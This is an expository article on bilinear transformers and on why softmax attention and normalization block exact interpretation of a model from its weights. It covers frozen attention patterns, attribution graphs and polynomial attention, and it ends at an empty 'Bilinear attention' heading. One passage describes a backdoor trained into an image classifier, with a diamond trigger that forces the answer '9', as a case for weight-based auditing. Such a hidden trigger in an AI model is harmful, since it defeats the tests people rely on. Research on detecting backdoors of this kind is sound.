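# Softmax attention and normalization in bilinear transformers: what still blocks exact analysis from weights

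## Bilinear layers and the two operations that are not polynomial

A bilinear layer in a neural network computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them element by element. Its outputs are therefore quadratic polynomials whose coefficients can be calculated directly from the weights. This interests researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute, because they can usually study a network's nonlinear steps only by running inputs through them. The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, can use a bilinear layer in every block, but it also contains softmax attention and normalization. These two operations are not polynomials, so the same algebra cannot be applied to the whole model.

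### How a transformer produces a prediction

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, typically of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the model as operations on a residual stream, which has one vector per token position. Each layer reads from the stream and changes it only by adding its output, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

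Attention layers, which move information between positions, alternate with feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, which work on each position separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters. In most current models, a normalization step rescales each layer's input vector. An unembedding matrix turns the last residual vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

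### The bilinear layer and its coefficients

A standard feed-forward layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, applies an activation function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common activation function is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, shows why the activation function makes the layer hard to analyze. The activated values equal m(x) ⊙ Wx, where ⊙ means elementwise multiplication and m(x) contains the factor by which the activation function scales each entry. With ReLU, each factor is one or zero. In general, the only way to find m(x) is to run the input through the layer, which is circular if the aim is to explain what the layer does.

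A bilinear layer puts a linear function where m(x) stood:

y = D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

L, R and D are weight matrices. The SwiGLU layer common in current language models has the same form, except that it applies a smooth activation function to one of the two factors.

Multiplying out the product gives the polynomial. Hidden unit h computes (Σᵢ Lₕᵢxᵢ)(Σⱼ Rₕⱼxⱼ), and D mixes the hidden units into outputs, so output k is

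yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Bₖᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ, with Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₕ Dₖₕ Lₕᵢ Rₕⱼ

The array B is a third-order tensor, a table with one index for the output and two for the pair of inputs, and it describes the layer completely. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that this is no longer true when the layer has an activation function. One can still stack the three matrices of a SwiGLU layer into a three-index array, but that array doesn't act on an input the way B does.

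Often only one direction u in the output space matters, such as the direction that raises the logit of a particular token. Summing the slices of B, weighted by the entries of u, gives a square matrix Q, and the layer's output along u is xᵀQx. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) calls Q an interaction matrix, since the entry in row i and column j shows how strongly inputs i and j act together.

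About half of the information in Q is redundant, because only the symmetric part of Q affects xᵀQx. Q is the sum of a symmetric part ½(Q + Qᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(Q − Qᵀ), which satisfies Aᵀ = −A. Since xᵀAx is a number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx, so it is zero for every input x. Symmetrization discards A and leaves a matrix with real eigenvalues and orthogonal eigenvectors, which is much easier to decompose.

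Adding biases changes little. Appending a constant 1 to x turns the biases into extra columns of L and R, and the polynomial then has linear and constant terms as well as quadratic ones.

### A two-dimensional example

Take two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Let L have rows (1, 4) and (0, 1), let R have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let D add the two hidden units. Then

y = (x₁ + 4x₂)·x₁ + x₂·x₂ = x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂²

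The interaction matrix computed directly from the weights has rows (1, 0) and (4, 1). Its symmetric part has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), with the coefficient 4 split equally between the two off-diagonal entries. On the input (1, 2), the layer computes 9·1 + 2·2 = 13, and the symmetric matrix also gives 1 + 8 + 4 = 13.

A second layer with L rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and R rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) computes x₁(x₁ + 2x₂) + x₂(2x₁ + x₂), which is the same polynomial. The two layers have different raw weights, but their matrices are identical after symmetrization.

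The symmetric matrix has eigenvalues 3 and −1, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the output can also be written as 3/2·(x₁ + x₂)² − 1/2·(x₁ − x₂)². For nonzero inputs, the output is positive when x₁ = x₂ and negative when x₁ = −x₂. The eigenvalues also guarantee that the output lies between −1 and 3 for every input of length 1, including untested ones.

### What exact weight-based analysis means

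Weight-based analysis means trying to derive what a model computes from its parameters, without running it on data. This can be exact for a polynomial because finitely many coefficients determine the whole function, and two polynomials that agree on all inputs have the same coefficients. In the example, the values at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 1, 1 and 6, which determine all three coefficients.

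The same holds for polynomials of higher degree, where the degree is the largest number of copies of the input multiplied together in any term. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) build on a classical result called polarization, which matches each polynomial of a given degree with exactly one symmetric tensor. They are partly motivated by safety, because tests on data can miss a backdoor, a behavior that someone has trained into a model and that appears only on special inputs. They trained a classifier of house numbers to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the image. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. The ordinary test results did not reveal the backdoor, but the coefficients must encode it.

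A stack of bilinear layers can have an exact polynomial form that is too large to write out. Degrees multiply when layers stack, so six bilinear layers in a row give a polynomial of degree up to 2⁶ = 64. With 512-dimensional vectors plus the constant, the full tensor for one output would have 513⁶⁴ entries, a number with 174 digits. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead keep one small tensor per layer, so storage grows only linearly with depth, and they compute properties of the whole stack one layer at a time.

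Practical methods symmetrize each layer separately, because symmetrizing the full tensor would require building it. As a result, two stacks can compute the same polynomial and still have different layer tensors after symmetrization. For example, one stack might compute x₁x₂ and then square it, while another computes x₁² and x₂² and then multiplies them. Symmetrized weights match the function completely for a single layer, but for a deep stack, practical methods give a somewhat weaker match than the theorem does.

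### Softmax attention

An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. For position i, a head computes a score for each position j up to and including i:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The head then adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ to the residual stream at position i. The matrix A is the attention pattern.

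Elhage and colleagues group an attention head's four weight matrices into two products. The query-key product W_Qᵀ W_K, or QK circuit, sets the attention pattern, and the output-value product W_O W_V, or OV circuit, sets what the head copies from a position that receives weight. The attention score computed with the QK circuit is a quadratic polynomial, much like the output of a bilinear layer except that its two vectors come from different positions. The OV circuit is linear. Without the softmax, the head's output would be a polynomial of degree 3, with two copies of the input in the score and one in the copied vector.

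The exponential in softmax is not a polynomial because its power series, 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 and so on, never ends, so it has no finite degree. The division is a separate problem because it makes each attention weight depend on the scores at all positions. Two positions with scores 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a third position with score 2 lowers the first weight to 0.47, although the first position's score has not changed. How much a head takes from a token therefore cannot be computed from that token and the destination alone.

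The softmax at the end of the model is much less of a problem, because nothing comes after it. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so an exact formula for the logits already determines which token is more likely and by what factor. For example, Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear classifier to answer "True" if a handwritten digit resembled a particular target image or its photographic negative, and "False" otherwise. Without using the data or the final softmax, they took the "True" logit minus the "False" logit as the output direction and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed the similarity to the target.

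### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Normalization keeps the vectors in the residual stream from drifting in size as layers add to them. The simpler of the two common versions is RMSNorm, for root mean square. Modular's *rms_norm*, a page of software documentation, gives the formula as

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

where g is a learned vector of gains and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm is older. As the tutorial *Chapter 7 · RMSNorm* explains, it first subtracts the mean of the entries, then divides by their standard deviation, and has a learned bias b as well as a gain:

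LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε) + b

Most of layer normalization can be merged into the weights of the next layer, because subtracting the mean is a linear map, the gain is a diagonal matrix and the bias is a constant. The normalization scale in the denominator cannot be merged, because the model recomputes it at each token. Elhage and colleagues therefore folded layer normalization into neighboring weights only "up to a variable scaling" and otherwise ignored it.

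Without normalization, the layer from the worked example returns 13 on the input (1, 2) and 52 on (2, 4), since doubling the input quadruples the output of this quadratic. With RMSNorm in front, omitting the gain and the tiny ε, it returns 5.2 on both. The square root and division in RMSNorm remove the input vector's length, so the coefficients of the quadratic no longer describe the layer's response to the raw residual stream.

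No polynomial can equal softmax or RMSNorm exactly. A nonconstant polynomial grows without limit in some direction, but attention weights stay between 0 and 1, and the output of RMSNorm, before the gain, never has a norm greater than the square root of its dimension. Every block has its own attention softmaxes. A transformer with n blocks that normalizes before each attention and bilinear layer, and once more before the unembedding, applies RMSNorm 2n + 1 times.

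### From proposal to trained models

The study by Elhage and colleagues covered only transformers without feed-forward layers, because nobody could linearize those layers. In 2023, Sharkey proposed using bilinear layers so that the analysis could include them. Sharkey wrote out a one-layer transformer with both attention and a bilinear layer, but each attention pattern still contained a softmax. Noam Shazeer had already tested bilinear layers in 2020, in language models of about 120 million parameters, and found them at least as good per parameter as ReLU layers and only slightly worse than SwiGLU.

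*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, June 2024) analyzed trained bilinear layers in small image classifiers and a one-layer language model. Removing all normalization from the language model had no observed effect on its validation loss, the error on text held out from training. But a single layer is a very easy case. A larger study by Pearce and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, used language models of 6, 12 and 16 layers, the largest with 335 million parameters. It changed only the feed-forward layers and kept standard attention and normalization.

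Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers raised the loss only slightly in the 6-layer model. Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU after the same number of passes through the data, and practically no difference for equal training time. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025), however, proposes a new activation function because bilinear layers sometimes have worse performance and data efficiency.

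These models allow an exact account of each feed-forward layer in terms of the vector it receives. That vector has already passed through a normalization and, by the later layers, many softmaxes, so the account does not extend back to the tokens. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that non-polynomial steps between components block the calculation from weights, especially for mechanisms that span several layers. Riggs (2026) concludes in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* that the softmax in attention has to be replaced with a polynomial.

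## Holding attention patterns fixed

Researchers can do exact algebra on much of a model with softmax attention by treating the softmax's output as a constant. They run the model on one input, record every head's attention pattern, and analyze the model with those patterns fixed, which makes each head a linear map. This approach has become standard in work on large models. The resulting analysis holds only for that input and doesn't explain how the model computed the patterns.

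### Attention-only transformers as sums of paths

Elhage and colleagues developed the approach on attention-only transformers, small models with one or two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward layers. Leaving out normalization, a one-layer model of this kind computes the logits at position i as

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U W_OVʰ W_E tⱼ

Here tⱼ is a vector with a 1 in the entry for the token at position j and zeros elsewhere. W_E and W_U are the embedding and unembedding matrices, and W_OVʰ is head h's OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues call this rewrite "path expansion". It turns a product of layers into a sum in which each term corresponds to one route from the tokens to the logits. The direct path uses only the current token, so it can capture only which tokens tend to follow that one. Each head adds a path that starts from earlier tokens.

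The pattern Aʰ depends on the tokens through the softmax, so the formula is not linear in them. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe running the model twice, recording the patterns in the first run and reusing them in the second. In the second run, the logits are exactly a linear function of the tokens.

The matrix W_U W_OVʰ W_E depends only on the weights. Its entry for each pair of tokens gives the change in one token's logit when the head attends fully to the other. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries per head. Elhage and colleagues summarized these matrices by their eigenvalues and concluded that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token made the model more likely to predict that same token next.

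In the expanded weights, Elhage and colleagues also found many errors that arise because a head's QK and OV circuits act separately. Suppose a head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit then raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit has no information about whether "in" or "at" is attending to "keep", so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

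### Composition between heads

In a model with two attention layers, a path can pass through no head, through one head, or through one head in each layer. With H heads per layer, there are (1 + H)² paths. With 12 heads per layer, there are 169: the direct path, 24 paths through one head, and 144 through two.

Two heads in sequence act like a single virtual head. If h is in the earlier layer and g in the later one, the virtual head has the attention pattern AᵍAʰ and the output-value matrix W_OVᵍ W_OVʰ. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token together carry information forward two positions. This is called V-composition because the earlier head's output enters the later head's value vectors.

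The earlier head's output can also enter the later head's queries or keys, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition and K-composition. These change where the later head attends, so an analysis with frozen patterns cannot show them. Their main example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose "Aunt Sally" has occurred once and the text has just reached "Aunt" again. A first-layer head has copied information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" also records that "Aunt" came before it. The induction head, in the second layer, attends to positions whose previous token matches the current one. Here it attends to "Sally" and raises that token's logit.

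Elhage and colleagues measured the contribution of virtual heads by freezing attention patterns. They recorded all the patterns, then reran the model with the patterns fixed while removing every path that went through more than a chosen number of heads. Virtual heads made little difference to the loss, and single heads in the second layer mattered most, so the paths that carried information in this model were short. The K-composition that determined where the induction heads attended was more elaborate, but freezing the patterns takes its result as given.

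### Adding a bilinear layer

A standard feed-forward layer prevents path expansion because applying an activation function to a sum is not the same as applying it to each part and adding the results. A bilinear layer replaces the activation function with a product, which distributes over sums. Sharkey used this to extend path expansion to a transformer with one attention layer followed by one bilinear layer.

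Write eᵢ for the embedding of the token at position i, and aʰᵢ = Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_OVʰ eⱼ for the vector that head h adds there. The bilinear layer then receives xᵢ = eᵢ + Σₕ aʰᵢ. If B(u, v) stands for D(Lu ⊙ Rv), the layer's output is

B(xᵢ, xᵢ) = B(eᵢ, eᵢ) + Σₕ B(aʰᵢ, eᵢ) + Σₕ B(eᵢ, aʰᵢ) + Σₕ Σ_g B(aʰᵢ, aᵍᵢ)

- B(eᵢ, eᵢ) combines the current token's embedding with itself and involves no attention.
- B(aʰᵢ, eᵢ) combines what head h brought from other positions, which enters through L, with the current token, which enters through R.
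- B(eᵢ, aʰᵢ) is the same combination with the roles of L and R exchanged.
- B(aʰᵢ, aᵍᵢ) combines the outputs of two heads, or of one head with itself.

A term of the last kind is Σⱼ Σₖ Aʰᵢⱼ Aᵍᵢₖ B(W_OVʰ eⱼ, W_OVᵍ eₖ). Heads h and g attend to source positions j and k separately, and the layer multiplies the information they bring to position i, so it can respond to a pair of earlier tokens. This differs from a virtual head, which passes information through one position on its way to another. Sharkey's notation for the two patterns, AʰAᵍ, looks like the matrix product in a virtual head but does not mean that here.

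The whole model has one direct path from embedding to logits, H paths through a head alone, and (1 + H)² paths through the bilinear layer, since each of the layer's two inputs can be the embedding or any head's output. The total is 1 + H + (1 + H)², or 182 for 12 heads. Symmetrizing the layer makes B(u, v) equal to B(v, u), which leaves 104 distinct terms.

Sharkey left deeper models as an exercise. The number of paths grows very quickly with depth. In a second block, each of the 182 terms can bypass attention or pass through one of 12 heads, so 2,366 terms enter the second bilinear layer. That layer multiplies them in pairs, which brings the two-block model to 5,600,322 paths. For deeper models, researchers have to compute with the layers one at a time or pick out the paths that matter most.

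In Sharkey's formula, 180 of the 182 terms contain at least one attention weight, and therefore a softmax. The exceptions are the direct path and B(eᵢ, eᵢ). The formula leaves out normalization, and a model that normalizes would need fixed normalization scales as well as fixed attention patterns. With both fixed, a model with one bilinear layer is a quadratic polynomial in the token embeddings, with coefficients that depend on the input that produced the patterns.

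### What a frozen pattern keeps and what it loses

In the earlier example, two positions have scores of 2 and 0, which give them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If their values are the single numbers 1 and −1, the head's output is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. An analysis that holds these weights fixed gives the same output.

If the first value changes from 1 to 3 and the keys stay the same, the true output is 0.88·3 − 0.12 = 2.52. The calculation with frozen attention weights gives exactly this result, because the scores, and therefore the weights, have not changed.

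Now suppose the experimenter restores the value and edits the keys so that the scores become 0 and 2. The weights switch places and the true output becomes −0.76, but the frozen account still predicts 0.76. An edit to the residual stream usually changes keys and values together, and the frozen account can then predict a change that doesn't happen. If the two positions swap both their keys and their values, the true output stays at 0.76, but the frozen account predicts −0.76.

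Small edits cause errors too. Raising the second score from 0 to 0.1 lowers the true output from 0.76 to 0.74, and the frozen account predicts no change. The product rule shows why. A small change in Σⱼ Aⱼvⱼ has two parts:

Σⱼ Aⱼ dvⱼ + Σⱼ dAⱼ vⱼ

Changing the input changes an attention layer's output through both the values and the attention pattern, and freezing the pattern keeps only the change through the values. The frozen model still gives the correct output on the recorded input, but its slope there is generally wrong, whereas an ordinary linear approximation matches both.

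Freezing the attention patterns splits the model's output on the recorded input into contributions from each OV path that add up exactly to that output. It also correctly predicts how the output responds to any change that affects only the values. It cannot predict the effect of a change that alters the patterns, as most changes to the text do.

### Attribution graphs

The best-known current use of frozen patterns is the attribution graph in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which diagrams the steps a model takes to reach one token on one prompt. Its nodes are input tokens, output logits and features (directions in the model's activations that often correspond to a recognizable concept). Its edges show how strongly one node contributes to another.

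Ameisen and colleagues studied models with standard feed-forward layers, so they first replaced those layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which is easier to expand. This network is trained to imitate the feed-forward layers using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any token. For a given prompt, they recorded the attention patterns, the normalization scales and the transcoder's errors, and held them constant. The input to each feature is then a linear function of earlier features.

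The weight of an edge is a sum over paths, much as in an attention-only transformer. At every layer, a path either stays at its position in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or moves through a head, which multiplies the vector by the head's OV matrix and one recorded attention weight. The path's contribution is the product of these steps. A transformer with bilinear layers would not need a transcoder for this, because its feed-forward layers already expand exactly, though features might still make the result easier to read.

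Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer model reproduced the model's most likely next token on about half of a set of test prompts. Adding the recorded errors back in makes the match exact on the recorded prompt, but only by construction. To test whether the replacement works the same way as the original, they changed activations in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the differences grew over further layers. They also froze the original model's attention patterns in this comparison, so the test could not detect errors caused by freezing.

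Ameisen and colleagues report that holding attention patterns fixed makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. One is a longer version of the "Aunt Sally" example, which they gave to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but nothing in it explains why the model attended to that word. Another is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but omits the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct.

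*DifFRACT* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to an image generator, also stores the attention probabilities as constants. It leaves to future work the question of why the model attends where it does.

### A whole transformer as one linear operator

If a researcher freezes every nonlinear step, the entire model becomes a single linear map. Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, write this map out explicitly. They fix the attention patterns and normalization scales, and they replace each activation function φ with the recorded ratio φ(z)/z. This ratio is the factor m(x) that Sharkey considered circular. For a transformer that normalizes after each sublayer, block n becomes

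Tⁿ = 𝓛₂(𝓜 + I) 𝓛₁(𝓐 + I)

where 𝓐 is the frozen attention layer, 𝓜 the frozen feed-forward layer, 𝓛₁ and 𝓛₂ the frozen normalizations, and I the identity, which stands for the residual stream. Multiplying the blocks gives one operator T for the whole model. Apart from bias terms, the output at position i is Σⱼ Tᵢⱼxⱼ, where each Tᵢⱼ is a matrix that carries the input vector at position j to the output at position i.

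An attention pattern has one number for each pair of positions, while T has a full matrix for each pair. For 128 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, T has about 9.7 billion entries. Atad and colleagues usually compute only the part of T that affects one output position, and their experiments use models of up to about one billion parameters.

In their main test, they check whether T identifies the input tokens that matter. They reduce each Tᵢⱼ to a single relevance score, either the size of the matrix or how much xⱼ contributes to the actual output vector. They then mask up to 30% of the input, starting with the most relevant tokens, and measure how far the model's final hidden vector moves. A larger movement means a better ranking. For comparison, they also rank tokens with eight older methods that average or multiply attention patterns across heads and layers.

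| Model and task | T, by contribution to output | T, by matrix size | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base, images | above 0.82 | 0.66 | below 0.6 |
| BERT-Base, film reviews | above 0.158 | 0.101 | below 0.09 |
| ModernBERT-Base, film reviews | 0.112 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 3 270M, film reviews | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Pythia-1B, next token | 3.603 | 3.708 | 3.708 |
| Pico-570M, next token | 0.223 | 0.222 | 0.225 |
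| Phi-1.5, next token | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.934 |

The scores are comparable only within a row. Atad and colleagues get clearly better rankings on the classification tasks, but on next-token prediction a simple average over heads and layers does as well or slightly better. They suggest that language models rely mostly on nearby tokens, which would make masking tests less informative. The test only requires T to rank the tokens usefully. The masked text goes through the real model, which recomputes the attention patterns, so the results do not show that T can predict the effect of masking.

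A second experiment comes closer to testing prediction. Atad and colleagues averaged T over three examples of a relation, such as the one between an occupation and its usual workplace, and applied the average to new examples in Pythia-1B. On most relations, the averaged T matched the model's answer more often than an earlier linear method based on the model's ordinary derivatives. The comparison used input embeddings, although the earlier method was developed for vectors from the middle of the model. On some relations, including the typical age of people in an occupation, both methods did little better than chance.

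Atad and colleagues also prove a bound on the error when the input changes from X to X + ε:

error ≤ ‖T‖·‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖

F is the real model and T is the operator recorded on X. The last term is the size of the real change in the output, which is also the error from predicting no change. The bound therefore does not guarantee that T does better than that prediction.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach, holding the softmax, normalization and activation functions constant while computing the model's derivatives. On one short prompt, the resulting linear map reproduced the output vectors of several model families with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶. The exact formulas guarantee agreement on the recorded input, so the small error mainly confirms that the calculation is correct and is not evidence about any other input.

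### Reading the scores from the weights

Defenders of freezing can reply that where heads attend can be analyzed later, from the scores before the softmax. Each score is a bilinear form, xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK is the head's QK circuit. In the first layer of an attention-only model, the matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E gives the score for every pair of tokens, apart from the effects of position.

Path expansion extends this to later layers. In a two-layer model, the query and the key can each come directly from the embedding or through any of the H first-layer heads, so a second-layer score has (1 + H)² terms. In the important term for the induction head, the key comes through the previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues checked that the weight matrix in this term gives high scores to matching tokens, as their explanation requires. But the term also contains the previous-token head's attention pattern,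 so the later score is polynomial in the tokens only if the earlier patterns are held fixed.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They break the residual stream at the query and key positions into features and multiply out the bilinear form. The attention score becomes a sum of terms for pairs of features, plus terms for biases and for whatever the features miss. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of an attribution graph, so a reader can find the scores that matter.

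In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carry "Sally" forward respond to a feature for names of aunts and uncles at the earlier "Sally". Kamath and colleagues weakened this feature only where it entered the keys of between 3% and 10% of Haiku's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they got the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that other heads normally compensate when some stop attending, which an analysis with fixed attention patterns would miss.

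Kamath and colleagues also reversed an answer by changing where heads attend. Haiku outputs "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the color to "banana" when the color fits, and others when it doesn't. The researchers replaced part of the "yellow" information with "red" in the queries of these heads only. Attention moved from the first group to the second, and the answer changed to "no". As in the two-position example, the edit worked by changing the attention patterns, which an analysis that freezes these patterns would have missed.

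Other researchers have looked for simpler structure in the same scores:

- Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space shared by queries and keys into a few low-dimensional parts, and a head's score is high when the query and key line up in one of them.
- Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, identify the low-dimensional signals that cause attention between two tokens from a single run of the model, without a transcoder.
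- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a model with additional training that makes its attention sparse. When this model gave "small" as the opposite of "large", five query-key pairs in late layers carried 80% of the attribution between the "large" features and the answer.

These methods use the query-key weights, but they also need activations from running the model, so they are not purely weight-based.

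Even a complete account of the scores does not explain the attention pattern. Scores of 2 and 0 produce the same attention weights as scores of 7 and 5, because adding the same number to all of a query's scores does not change the softmax output. A large coefficient in the QK circuit may therefore have no effect on where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues noted that scores are not comparable between queries and that there is no obviously right way to rescale them. Kamath and colleagues point out that explaining why a head attends to one position may require explaining why it does not attend to the others. Their method lists the scores at all positions, but researchers still have to look through them by hand to find which competing positions mattered.

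## Polynomial replacements for softmax

Freezing an attention pattern leaves out how the head computes it. The alternative is to build the transformer so that the pattern is a polynomial in the residual stream. The simplest way is to delete the softmax and use the scores as weights. Other designs square the scores or multiply two sets of them. Much of this work aims to make attention more efficient on long texts, which doesn't require a polynomial, so some designs keep a division that stops the pattern from being one.

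### What softmax does to a set of scores

Suppose a head gives three positions the scores 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing by the total gives weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors. Its norm therefore can't exceed the largest norm among those vectors, however long the text is.

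Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of them doesn't change the weights. It is also very selective, giving a few keys large weights and most keys almost none. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention*, see this as a key reason softmax works well. Selectivity matters most in long texts. If 10,000 positions each have a score of 1, another position needs a score of about 10.2 to get half the total weight under softmax. It would need 100 if the weights were proportional to the squared scores, and 10,000 if they were proportional to the scores themselves.

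The table shows how the weights respond when all scores rise by 10 and when all of them double.

| Weights | Scores 3, 1, 0 | Scores 13, 11, 10 | Scores 6, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 |
| Scores | 3, 1, 0 | 13, 11, 10 | 6, 2, 0 |
| Scores divided by their sum | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.38, 0.32, 0.29 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| Squared scores | 9, 1, 0 | 169, 121, 100 | 36, 4, 0 |
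| Squared scores divided by their sum | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.43, 0.31, 0.26 | 0.90, 0.10, 0 |

On the original scores, squaring and dividing is even more selective than softmax. But it depends on the ratios between scores, not the differences, so adding 10 to every score nearly flattens the pattern. Doubling the scores sharpens softmax but doesn't change the squared version.

### Linear attention

Without the softmax, a head computes

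yᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢᵀ M xⱼ) W_OV xⱼ

where M is the QK circuit. This is the polynomial of degree 3 mentioned earlier, so doubling every input vector multiplies the output by 8.

Linear attention is named for its compute, which grows linearly with sequence length. Let qᵢ, kⱼ and vⱼ be the query, key and value vectors. Before the output matrix W_O, the head computes Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ)vⱼ, which equals (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ)qᵢ. The sum in parentheses doesn't involve the query, so the head can keep one d × d matrix, where d is the head dimension, and add vⱼkⱼᵀ to it at each new token. The compute per token therefore stays constant, whereas a softmax head has to go back over all earlier keys. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes such a matrix as a set of fast weights, which change as the network processes the input, unlike its trained parameters.

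Many versions of linear attention also divide by the sum of the scores, so that the weights add up to 1:

yᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢᵀ M xⱼ) W_OV xⱼ / Σⱼ xᵢᵀ M xⱼ

This is a polynomial of degree 3 divided by one of degree 2, and in general the result is not a polynomial. It is also undefined when the scores add up to zero, as 3, −1 and −2 do. Designers often avoid this by passing the queries and keys through a function with no negative outputs, such as ReLU, but ReLU isn't a polynomial.

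A ratio of polynomials still has finitely many coefficients, so its numerator and denominator could in principle be tracked separately, but every head has a different denominator at every position. With 8 heads and 512 positions, the first layer produces about 4,000 denominators. A second-layer head that sums over all positions would need a common denominator with a degree in the thousands.

### Squared scores

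Squaring each score gives

yᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢᵀ M xⱼ)² W_OV xⱼ

Squaring the score gives two copies of the query, two of the key and one of the value, so the degree is 5. *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (2025) calls the general version power attention, which raises the score to the power p and has degree 2p + 1. Higher powers give the largest scores a greater share of the weight. For example, fourth powers turn the scores 3, 1 and 0 into 81, 1 and 0, or about 99%, 1% and 0% of the total.

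*Conformal Transformations for Symmetric Power Transformers* (2025) recommends even powers because they never produce negative weights, but even powers also discard the sign of the score. With scores of 3, 1 and −3, softmax gives the third position a weight of 0.002. Squaring gives unnormalized weights of 9, 1 and 9, so the worst match to the query counts as much as the best. A trained model can adapt by making unwanted keys perpendicular to the query, which gives them a weight of exactly zero, whereas softmax weights are always positive.

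In squared attention with a denominator, one can freeze only the denominator, which is milder than freezing the whole attention pattern. For example, scores of 3 and 1 have squares of 9 and 1 and a denominator of 10, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If the second score rises to 3, the true weights become 0.5 and 0.5, but a frozen pattern still gives 0.9 and 0.1. Freezing only the denominator gives 0.9 and 0.9, which keeps the correct ratio but sums to 1.8 instead of 1.

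Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026), in *Reading Why*, use this method on a small transformer for optical and quantum hardware, where squared overlaps between vectors are easy to measure. The degree is 1 for the inputs, 2 for an overlap, 4 for its square and 5 after multiplying by the value. With every denominator held fixed, each class probability is a polynomial in the strengths of the input words. They then apply integrated gradients, which assigns credit to each word by adding up the model's slopes along a path from an empty input to the real one. For a polynomial, a finite number of points on the path gives the exact sum. In their two-block model, 100 points were enough for the words' contributions to match the total to within 10⁻¹³. For a softmax transformer of the same size, the typical gap with 4,096 points was 10⁻⁷, but the worst was 0.03.

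The exact sum ranked words about as well as a much simpler score, the model's gradient multiplied by the input. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, deleting the top-ranked word changed the model's answer for 44% of sentence pairs with the exact sum and 43% with the simpler score. Deleting a word also changes the denominators, which the exact calculation holds fixed.

### Bilinear attention

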